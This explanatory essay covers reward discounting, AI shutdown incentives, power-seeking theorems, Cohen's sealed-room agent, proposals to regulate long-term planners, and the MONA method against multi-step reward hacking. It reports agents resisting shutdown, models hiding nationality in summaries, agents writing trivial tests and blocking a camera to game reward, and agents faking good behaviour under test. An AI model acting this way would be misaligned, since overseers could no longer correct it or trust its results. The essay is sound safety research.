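Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has put concern for the long term in writing, as OpenAI did with its promise about long-term satisfaction. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, and treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. That standard is close to the reflective side in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

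Such statements let outsiders hold a company to what it says it wants, but they are not evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The reward signal used in training conflicted with that written aim, and the model learned the behavior that was rewarded.

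### Who decides what is good for the user

One objection to all these remedies is that they are paternalistic. Adults are entitled to seek comfort instead of criticism, and more than half of the people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the agreeable chatbot after trying the others. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the company decides what is good for them in the long run, it imposes one view of a good life on people who never asked for it, and it has a commercial interest in which view it chooses.

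A defender of hindsight ratings can reply that they don't require the company to decide anything, because users still do the judging, only later and with more information. In the simulated shop, the customer both set the requirement and regretted the purchase. This reply is convincing for televisions but weaker for personal advice, since months of conversation with a chatbot may change what someone later approves of. Hibbard's machine could likewise alter people until they were content, and their later satisfaction would then count in its favour.

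Another reply is that people don't know what they are choosing. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it was repeating their view. Someone who wants an honest opinion and gets flattery hasn't had their choice respected. But this can't explain every case. Many people in the later experiment chose the agreeable chatbot because it made them feel understood, and they seem to have known what they liked about it.

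The objection is also weaker against candour than against Hibbard's machine, which might withhold a pleasure that someone had asked for. A candid chatbot only tells people something they may not want to hear, and leaves the decision to them. Anthropic's constitution treats both flattery and paternalism as failures of care. In practice, a chatbot can easily slip from candour into paternalism, as when it answers a simple request with a lecture.

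OpenAI responded by letting users choose among several personalities and write their own instructions. This respects people who want encouragement, but it has them choose when flattery is most attractive, and the same experiment suggests that many would pick it. A reasonable compromise might be to make candour the default and let people ask openly for support when they want it, so that they know which they are getting.

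How a chatbot should treat people outside the conversation is a separate question. When it persuades a user that they have nothing to apologise for, it also harms the person who is owed the apology. That person gave no rating and made no choice, so respect for the user's wishes cannot justify the harm. Collecting a later rating from the user or raising γ would not add that person's interests to the reward.

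## A long-horizon agent and its off switch

Many AI safety researchers worry about the heavy weight on distant reward that Hibbard asked for, because it gives a powerful agent more reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Both are instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help it get reward later. Hibbard's machine would lose decades of reward if it were switched off. A chatbot that earns its last reward at the end of a reply has no such reason to keep running.

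### What an agent would pay to keep running

An agent earns 1 per step, and its operators will switch it off after ten steps. It can prevent this at a cost of 5 now, perhaps by copying itself to another computer. Prevention leaves the first ten rewards as they were and adds all the later ones, which are worth

γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + … = γ¹⁰/(1−γ)

Prevention is worthwhile when this sum exceeds 5, which requires γ above about 0.92. In the opening example, the agent refused the harmful pleasure once γ was above 0.909.

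| γ | Return from giving the harmful pleasure | Return from preventing shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| 0.91 | −0.01 | −0.7 |
| 0.95 | −0.9 | +7.0 |
| 0.99 | −8.9 | +85 |
| 0.999 | −98.9 | +985 |

The numbers are only illustrative. If preventing shutdown meant giving up 50 units of reward, the agent would accept shutdown at any γ up to about 0.98, which leaves an ample range in which it also refuses the pleasure. If it meant giving up only 1 unit, the threshold would drop to about 0.84, and no γ would make the agent both refuse the pleasure and accept shutdown. But both incentives grow with γ, so a designer who raises it to protect people from harmful pleasures also gives the agent more reason to resist shutdown. A more capable agent would presumably also find ways to resist that sacrifice less reward.

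The agent gains more by preventing an imminent shutdown than a distant one. If the operators will act after one step instead of ten, the agent loses γ/(1−γ) in discounted reward, which is 9 at γ = 0.9. It will therefore give up 5 units of reward to prevent this shutdown, though it ignores one ten steps away.

All this assumes that the agent receives positive reward while it runs and none after shutdown. An agent that receives a reward of -1 at every step would gain from shutdown, just as the punished agents in Knox and Stone's maze gained by ending the episode.

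Hibbard's machine also loses less from being shut down if its score covers people's happiness afterward, as his 2012 design would allow. It then loses only the difference it would have made to their happiness. Suppose people would average 0.8 with the machine and 0.75 without it. If preventing shutdown lowers the machine's score by 5, doing so is worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.991. At γ = 0.9999, though, the loss from shutdown is about 500. If the operators wanted to install a better machine, the replacement would raise the score, and a far-sighted machine would help them make the change, provided it agreed with them about which machine was better.

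An agent might also try to make every future interruption less likely. The AI researcher Michael Cohen gave a short version of this argument in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A very advanced reinforcement learner would be good at maximising reward, and maximising reward requires removing threats to it. If an agent earns 1 per step and faces a chance p of permanent interruption at each step, its return is

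1/(1 − γ(1−p))

At γ = 0.9, cutting p from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the return from 9.2 to 9.9. At γ = 0.9999, the same cut raises it from 99 to 909. Cohen adds that the risk never reaches zero, so such an agent could always use more energy to reduce it further. He says the conclusion holds only for agents that meet certain assumptions, including that they are able to take over, and that he is not predicting which agents people will build.

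### A theorem about power

An agent that earns 1 for every step it runs is a special case. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a much broader claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same few things useful, such as survival and resources, and would therefore probably pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

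They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they take many possible reward functions, find the best return the agent could get from s under each, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the return from the best policy starting in s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't influence it, and the factor (1−γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

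If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only receive that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. A room with two states, where the agent can stay in either, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine such states, the power is 0.9.

The theorem depends on a symmetry. One set of options "contains a copy" of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. The two-state room contains a copy of shutdown, since the shutdown state can be swapped with either state in the room. If shutdown is the best choice under some reward function, exchanging the rewards of the two swapped states makes the room the best choice. Every assignment of rewards that favours shutdown is therefore paired with one that favours staying on. So staying on is at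 least as good in at least half of all the ways to distribute the same rewards, which is all that "most reward functions" means in the theorem.

Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two states in the room in six ways. For an agent that cares only about where it ends up, shutdown is best in two of them and staying on is best in four. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guarantee from a half to three-quarters for a small example environment. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for the player in the video game Pac-Man.

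### Where the discount factor comes in

Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every γ, but only when the environment's symmetry covers every state along the agent's path. Few environments are that symmetric. Their result about shutdown needs much less symmetry, but it applies only to agents that maximise average reward per step, the limiting case of γ = 1, in which rewards along the way stop mattering.

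"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that an action which strictly increases power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is slightly below 1. It does not prove that such an action is also optimal for most reward functions at those values of γ. Its best-known claim, that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, is a conjecture.

A small extension of their example shows why γ should matter. An agent can shut down now, or it can pass through ten states and then settle in whichever of nine places pays best. All rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. The value of staying on, per step, is a weighted average of the ten rewards on the way, which average 0.5, and the best of the nine at the end, which averages 0.9. The last of these has a weight of γ¹⁰. The chance that staying on is the better choice is therefore

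0.5 + 0.4γ¹⁰

This is about 50 per cent at γ = 0.5, 64 per cent at 0.9 and 86 per cent at 0.99, and it approaches 90 per cent as γ approaches 1. A short-sighted agent gains little from options that open later, so it has no general tendency either way.

### What the theorem leaves open

Turner and colleagues name several limits of their result. It covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, while learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal. It counts every arrangement of rewards equally, although designers usually try to choose a good one. They also say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes power from others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), devotes a separate chapter to the further problem of moving from optimal to learned policies.

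For trained systems, this step is the most important one because training strengthens behaviour that has earned reward. An agent that never had an opportunity to disable its off switch during training was never rewarded for doing so, even if disabling it would be optimal. The agent might still disable the switch later, by generalising from other obstacles it learned to remove, but the theorem gives no probability for that.

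*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a broader case against the thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI systems threaten humanity, one has to show that they would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and proving that power is useful doesn't show this. Avoiding shutdown is also different from disempowering people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

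Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent by counting reward functions. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to rearrange the values that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

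In his cleverest objection, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so the danger is easy to solve. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all of Dreamland as one dull state, the number of states was never a good way to predict what it would do.

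This seems a strong objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of the off switch. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step outside Dreamland and nothing inside it will stay out, however many states Dreamland has. Thorstad would probably reply that advanced systems won't have such a crude goal. As evidence, he reports that the chatbot GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do when its reward depends on the outcome.

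### Discounting only the rewards that people control

One response is to make the agent discount future rewards heavily. A variant from online discussions among AI theorists would use two discount rates. The agent would discount human welfare as people do, but it would sharply discount the rewards that only people can give it, such as approval. It would then have little reason to upset people today to collect more approval later.

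The proposal treats welfare differently for a sensible reason. A machine that discounted people's welfare much faster than they do could credibly threaten them with a terrible future, because it would give that future little weight.

In the off-switch example, an agent that discounts approval at γ = 0.9 would lose only about 3.5 through shutdown, less than it would lose by preventing shutdown. But if its reward also includes people's welfare, discounted at γ = 0.9999, and it improves their lives by 0.05 per step, it again loses about 500, so it would still resist shutdown for people's own good despite its impatience about approval.

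Using two rates also makes the agent inconsistent over time. If it will face a choice in 20 steps between approval worth 1 and welfare worth 0.5, it now values them at 0.12 and 0.50 and plans to choose welfare. When it makes the choice, it values them at 1 and 0.5 and takes the approval. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to restrict its own future choices, for example by cutting off its later access to approval, which would also cut off the operators' influence over it.

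Critics in the same discussions thought the plan relied too much on bargaining. People can steer a machine with rewards only while they control the rewards, and a more powerful machine could take them.

### An agent that stops counting when the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes a sharper limit. Its agent acts in episodes of a fixed number of steps and maximises only the reward in the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives the rewards. To leave, the operator must press a button that ends the episode and then opens the door. The agent's output can therefore affect the outside world only after the agent has received all the reward it is maximising.

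Power in the outside world is therefore useless to the agent, even if it understands how to get it. A shutdown after the episode also doesn't reduce its reward, at any γ, but a shutdown during the episode can. If the operators stop a ten-step episode after three steps, an undiscounted agent loses seven rewards and would give up 5 units of reward to prevent that. The agent also has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the last step.

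The agent might still misunderstand its situation. It learns by comparing models of the world with what it observes, and some false models might fit the observations just as well as a correct one, but imply that the current reward depends on events outside the room. An agent that believed such a model could start to seek influence outside the room. The design therefore favours models that need little computer memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assume that any such false model that fits the observations needs more memory than a correct one, because it has to represent more of the world.

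Under this assumption, they prove that if the penalty on memory is severe enough, the agent will very probably use only harmless models from some point on. They also prove that it eventually earns at least about as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. To support the assumption, they looked at a public leaderboard of learning programs and found that, among the above-median performers, memory use rose with the size of the environment. They call this only a proof of concept.

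The guarantee establishes nothing definite about the agent's early behavior. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter expect that the agent would quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Their argument is plausible but informal. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, so any practical version would be an approximation that the proof doesn't cover.

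They discuss two ways the agent could misbehave inside the room. It might give the operator a convincing but false answer, since the operator's judgement determines the reward. They consider this a safe failure, because people can discover the error and try again. The agent might also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator rewards it. They argue that it can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. But an operator might unknowingly do something harmful, such as giving a medical treatment whose side effects appear years later. The agent would have no reason to warn about those side effects unless the operator asked and could check the answer.

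### The proposal to restrict long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) later applied the argument to policy in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*. They proposed that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, were among the co-authors. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan that it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. Far-sighted reinforcement learners are the main example.

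The case for a ban rests on the difficulty of testing. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers must give it either a real opportunity, which is dangerous, or a fake one. An agent that recognises the fake has a reason to behave well until its release. Cohen said in the interview that years of successful tests on weaker agents would reveal nothing about an agent that could recognise the tests as fake. The problem is worst with far-sighted agents, because behaving well until release means giving up early reward for later reward, which a myopic agent wouldn't do.

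Cohen proposes that regulators list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, estimate how much computing power they require, and forbid long-term planning agents above that level. Regulators could exempt systems that only imitate people, since Cohen expects a perfect imitation of a person to act no more effectively than that person. He accepts that the ban would also cover harmless agents, and says that some long-term planners could be "magnificent". Nobody yet knows how to tell harmless agents from dangerous ones, so he would relax the rules only as the science improves. As smaller steps, he suggests export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests.

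Regulators can measure computing power fairly well, but planning horizons are much harder to measure. Because γ discounts reward per step, a law would have to set a limit on the horizon in calendar time. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* points out how hard it is to know where to set such a limit. A company could also evade the limit by training formally myopic agents and keeping the versions with the best long-term results, much as the outer process did in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues.

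Osogami's position paper *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) also identifies long-term planning as a danger, but proposes regulating agents by how far they operate on their own rather than by computing power. An inspector could observe this more easily, but it shows how much an agent does without supervision, not how far ahead its reward extends.

The proposal has attracted some academic interest (one database listed 32 citations of Cohen, Kolt and colleagues by July 2026), but no law or bill appears to use an agent's planning horizon as its test. Cohen said that California's SB 1047, the most prominent AI bill of 2024, was not really about loss of control. The bill dealt with harms such as mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage, and the governor vetoed it.

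Lawmakers have since proposed rules closer to Cohen's concern. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it would permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill defines the systems it covers by what they can do, so it would apply to a superintelligent agent in a sealed room as well as one with a horizon of a century.

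### The costs of a short horizon

An agent with γ = 0.9 accepts the distant shutdown, but it also gives people the harmful pleasure. This is Hibbard's original problem, and every proposal to shorten the horizon must address it. The agent in the sealed room has the same problem, since side effects that appear after the episode don't reduce its reward. Ignoring those effects may be reasonable for a system that answers questions experts can check, but it is much less reasonable for a machine that people would use because it knows more than they do.

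Short-horizon agents may also be less useful. Cohen concedes that his sealed agent could not deal with the economy at high frequency, because a person has to carry each answer out of the room. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to prefer agents without that restriction. Competition between machines may also favour patient agents. If resources grow by 1 per cent per step, an agent that saves everything has nearly 145 times as much after 500 steps, while an agent that discounts by 10 per cent per step would rather spend at once. If only cautious developers build agents that discount this steeply, the agents that save may end up with most of the resources.

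A short horizon also does little to prevent fast damage. The discount factor γ affects how soon an action must bring reward for the agent to value it, but not how long the action's effects last. An agent that looks one minute ahead could delete a hospital's records for a reward that arrives in ten seconds. If someone tried to switch it off, this agent could have as much reason to resist as the agent with γ = 0.9 had when shutdown was one step away.

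### Long tasks and long horizons

An agent that works for a long time does not necessarily value distant reward. A trainer could reward every step of a thousand-step task separately, and then even a myopic agent might finish it. If the only reward comes at the end, the agent needs a γ close to 1, as does a chatbot whose long reply gets a single rating. But if no reward follows the task, even an agent with γ = 1 gains nothing by running after it ends, so it has a reason to avoid interruption only during the task.

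A system with a very short horizon can still produce long plans. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen agreed that ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to give the correct label, could be called a very myopic kind of reinforcement learning. A language model trained only to predict the next word can write a ten-year business plan because people have written many such plans. If software then carries out the plan, the effects extend ten years ahead, even though training rewarded only predicting the next word.

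The essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that the two are nonetheless hard to separate in practice. To finish a long and difficult project, a system has to keep finding new ways around obstacles, and a system that does this reliably already behaves as though it wants a particular outcome. This is a good reason to expect the system to persist during a task, and an off switch may be one of the obstacles. It is weaker evidence that the system would keep pursuing anything after the task ends. That may depend on how training shapes an agent's aims, a question that also arises for MONA.

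Events in 2026 made the worry about persistent agents more concrete. The office of Senator Bernie Sanders cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) mentions agents that planned how to cheat on tests and hacked real companies. The public accounts do not establish whether the discount rate was a cause, because they do not compare these agents with otherwise identical ones trained at a lower γ.

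## Training that looks one step ahead, with approval that looks further

Shortening an agent's horizon weakens its reasons to resist a distant shutdown, but a short-sighted agent also gives people the harmful pleasure. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that tries to avoid both problems, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent learns only from the reward for its immediate step, but an overseer, which may be a person or another model, adds to that reward a judgement of whether the step is good for the future. This resembles the maze experiments, in which TAMER could use a γ of 0 because the trainers knew the way to the water.

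### Approval in place of the return

In state s, an ordinary reinforcement learner looks for the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + γ × (expected return from the next state)

A MONA agent looks for the action that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The agent's own γ is 0, so later rewards influence it only through the overseer's guess about them. In the example of the harmful pleasure, r is +1. An overseer who foresees the harm and discounts it at γ = 0.95 sets A at −1.9. The total is −0.9, and the agent refuses without looking ahead at all.

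MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return through at least two steps that work only in combination. An ordinary learner finds such plans because a high reward at the end strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. Under MONA, the reward for an early step depends only on how the overseer judges that step at the time. The agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a trick that the overseer doesn't understand, even if the overseer would never have detected it.

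This works only if the overseer judges each step by its predicted consequences. If approval depended on the actual consequences, later rewards would affect the training signal for earlier steps, as they do with the ordinary return.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that short-sighted training doesn't have to limit an agent to its overseer's level. For example, a person might know how long they would take to walk home from any street corner. An agent that uses these estimates to always move to the corner with the shortest remaining time gets home at least as fast as the person would, and often faster. If the estimates describe the best possible walker, the agent also takes the best possible route.

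### One training step

In the first of three experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests for the program, each an input with the correct output, and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of those ten tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The other model's score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

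Suppose the model tries a demanding set of tests and an easy set for the same problem, and every test is correct. Its program passes 70 per cent of the demanding tests and all of the easy ones. With γ = 1, the two methods credit the writing of the tests as follows:

| | Demanding tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.8 | 1.1 |
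| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training makes the model more likely to write easy tests next time. MONA splits the episode into two one-step episodes before updating the model, so the program's score affects only how the model writes programs.

MONA gives the model no reason to prefer demanding tests either, because the test score ignores coverage. In this experiment, MONA relies on the model already tending to write reasonably varied tests. The test score alone might slightly favour easy tests, because they are easier to get right.

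### What the agents learned

The programming models behaved as expected from this arithmetic. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA produced programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. After about 500 updates, the model trained the ordinary way typically wrote one trivial test ten times, then a program that could do little more than pass it. The researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this subtly affected the learning.

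In the second experiment, the same kind of model handled invented loan applications. It had to summarise each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that referred to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and with nationality every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

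With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 with almost no penalties, because the tone of its summaries conveyed nationality without naming it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score.

The penalty did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still conveyed nationality indirectly. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. A designer can therefore get hidden reasoning without punishing open reasoning.

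The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid world with a longer horizon. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. If it blocks the camera first, it can push in both boxes. The extra steps reduce its reward by at most 0.5, so an agent with γ = 1 always gets more total reward by pushing in the second box if there is time.

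Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final results for neural-network agents from data the MONA team released. Agents with ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. MONA agents hacked it 0.0 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent.

The approval in that comparison was perfect, because the researchers computed it from a policy that already did the task as intended. The figures therefore show that a myopic agent can follow an ideal overseer, but not that it will behave well under a real one.

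Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly. With less accurate approval, it often failed to finish and needed a longer horizon. When the horizon became too long, the agent started blocking the camera. Usually a range of intermediate horizons produced good behaviour, and this range was wider when blocking the camera took more work. A designer who does not know how the agent will exploit its reward cannot know where that range ends.

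A longer horizon does not always bring a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the path with a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses the one with −91. For the same reason, a myopic agent might start a reward hack by chance, but they consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for one.

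### When approval depends on outcomes

Letting the overseer see what happens, in order to improve its predictions, can bring back reward hacking. This happened in a variant of the loan experiment, where a separate model with fixed weights made the decision after each summary, and the quality of that decision became the summary's approval. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it still learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to use nationality.

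This seems to contradict the result from the simulated shop, where Liang and colleagues made a chatbot more honest by showing raters the outcome of a purchase. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that work and argue that, for very capable systems, approval based on foresight will be safer than approval based on hindsight. They would use other methods to handle flattery and similar single-step failures.

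The results probably differed because one outcome was more trustworthy than the other. In the shop, nothing the chatbot said could change whether the television met the customer's requirement. In the loan experiment, the outcome was a score that rewarded unfair decisions, so better information about it taught the model to be unfair. Hindsight helps when the later measurement is trustworthy. People's later satisfaction, which Hibbard wanted to use, is somewhere in between, because a capable machine could influence it.

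Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. One of the safest is for overseers to approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan they could not carry out. A less restrictive method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right in many cases, is to ask overseers how useful a step looks, assuming that the agent will continue from there. Overseers could also consult a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. But traders might predict that a step will lead to a high score without revealing that the score comes from a trick, and the overseers would then reward the trick. In the least safe method, overseers observe the real outcome and calculate approval from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

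### What the overseer cannot see

The main drawback of MONA is that an agent doesn't learn good steps that the overseer cannot recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert observers first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer with ordinary human foresight would have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In Go this would be a loss with no compensating benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, a baffling step with a high return may be a discovery or a reward hack, and the overseer often can't tell which.

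Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They do not recommend it for the systems of their time, because monitoring can still catch most reward hacking and MONA would reduce performance for little gain in safety. Human foresight will be least adequate for the systems that most need MONA, so the method is likely to reduce their performance the most.

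The method also doesn't address individual steps that look good but aren't. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could still write a program that passed the visible tests without solving the problem. Designers therefore have to make steps small enough to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than its overseer.

An overseer can also judge by immediate appeal, and then Hibbard's worry about the machine becomes a worry about the overseer. The reward for giving the harmful pleasure depends entirely on what the overseer foresees:

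| The overseer's view of the later harm | Approval | Immediate reward plus approval |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees all of it, discounts at γ = 0.95 | −1.90 | −0.90 |
| Foresees half of it, discounts at γ = 0.95 | −0.95 | +0.05 |
| Foresees all of it, discounts at γ = 0.9 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| Foresees none of it | 0 | +1.00 |

The agent refuses only under the overseer in the first row. The other overseers have the two faults that Hibbard found in unhappy people, a poor model of what will make someone happy and too little weight on the future. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings of single replies already has something close to MONA, with its users as overseers. The flattering version of GPT-4o suggests what happens when users approve of what pleases them immediately. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy.

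Careful overseers have a related difficulty, because they must learn about a step to judge it, and what they learn may persuade them. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted agents, adapts an example from the researcher Richard Ngo in which an agent plans to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. Overseers who read the propaganda may be won over and approve, but they cannot judge its effect on readers without reading it. If they try to be cautious by disapproving whenever they are unsure, the agent can take only actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain. It might then choose something pleasant over a difficult course of study.

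MONA removes the agent's incentive to use its present step to make the overseer easier to please later, though the agent still has a reason to win approval for that step, by persuasion if necessary. Hibbard's machine gave up 20 immediately to gain 0.2 per step by altering people so that they were content with less. A MONA agent that did the same would receive only the loss of 20 and whatever approval or disapproval the overseer gave the plan.

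### Learning to approve

The perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox does not exist outside a grid world, so Heath tried replacing it with learned approval. Two models learned from examples, one to estimate the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it belonged to the hack. The agent's reward was the difference between the two estimates.

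In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. It mostly failed to do the task. Heath concludes that the hard part now is building learned overseers with enough foresight to be useful without bringing back reward hacking.

The experiment is too small to establish that. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original agents trained for about a million. The low success rate may be due more to short training than to poor approval, and the absence of hacking is weak evidence because the agent had hardly learned to push a box. Heath presents these runs as a pilot. The comparison between ordinary training and MONA comes from the original team's data, so it is not an independent replication.

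### Whether the agent inherits the horizon of its training

All of this concerns what the training rewards, and a model that has learned from one-step rewards might still care about what happens much later. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that a model won't attempt it. *Open Problems with Myopia* likewise distinguishes myopic training, which describes the rewards, from myopic cognition, which describes what the model is trying to achieve.

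*Non-myopia stories* (2023) describes ways in which an agent trained only on immediate reward could still come to care about later reward. Its running example is a machine that collects stamps and receives a reward each evening for that day's stamps. This training doesn't reward the machine for caring about tomorrow's stamps, but it doesn't penalise such concern either, as long as the machine collects just as many stamps today.

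Imitation is one route to long-term aims. A language model learns from text written by people who save for retirement, build companies and plan for their grandchildren. If someone asks it to run a business as a particular entrepreneur would, it may adopt that person's long-term aims along with their manner, regardless of the time horizon used in its later training.

Generalisation could also give an agent long-term aims. "Collect as many stamps as possible" and "collect as many stamps as possible before midnight" lead to the same behaviour during a single day. The first aim is simpler because it has no deadline, and learning methods often favour simpler rules. This argument is plausible but far from conclusive. A network might instead learn habits that worked in the past without adopting either aim, and nobody has a reliable way to measure which aim is simpler for a given network.

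The route to long-term goals that matters most for MONA is through rewards that depend on predicted consequences. Suppose a programmer rates each new feature that a model writes by guessing how many users it will attract. To get high ratings, the model may learn to predict user numbers itself and choose the features that bring in the most. It would then be pursuing an outcome months away, even though it received each reward immediately. *Non-myopia stories* credits this argument to Ngo. The argument applies directly to MONA because non-myopic approval also depends on predicted consequences.

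Whether this defeats the purpose of MONA depends on which aim the model learns. A model that pursues the programmer's approval and a model that pursues more users will write the same features as long as the programmer accurately predicts which features attract users. If the second model finds a feature that would attract many users through a trick the programmer cannot understand, MONA gives no extra reward for it, so training doesn't strengthen that choice. But if the model already pursues more users as an end in itself, it may choose the feature anyway after training. MONA controls which plans training strengthens, but the aims a model learns also depend on how it generalises.

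More speculatively, concern for the future could itself raise a model's reward during training. Suppose the stamp collector has come to want only blue stamps. If it cares only about today, it ignores other colours and scores badly. But if it cares about blue stamps years from now, it might collect every colour during training so that training doesn't change its aims. Training could then favour the far-sighted version. This would require the model to understand its own training quite well, and training might just as easily correct its taste in stamps.

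The experiments on these questions are few and simple. Krueger and colleagues got learners to care about later episodes by adding an outer process that copied successful learners. *Non-myopia stories* notes that a simple learner in the same work did so without that process.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a test of this kind. An agent can press a button that gives it +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present should press it. But it might refrain if it believes its predecessor reasoned just as it does, because if every agent presses, each gets −9 per episode, and if none does, each gets 0. Refusing to press therefore doesn't prove that an agent values the future. Training on each episode separately should discourage this reasoning, since pressing always earns more within the episode.

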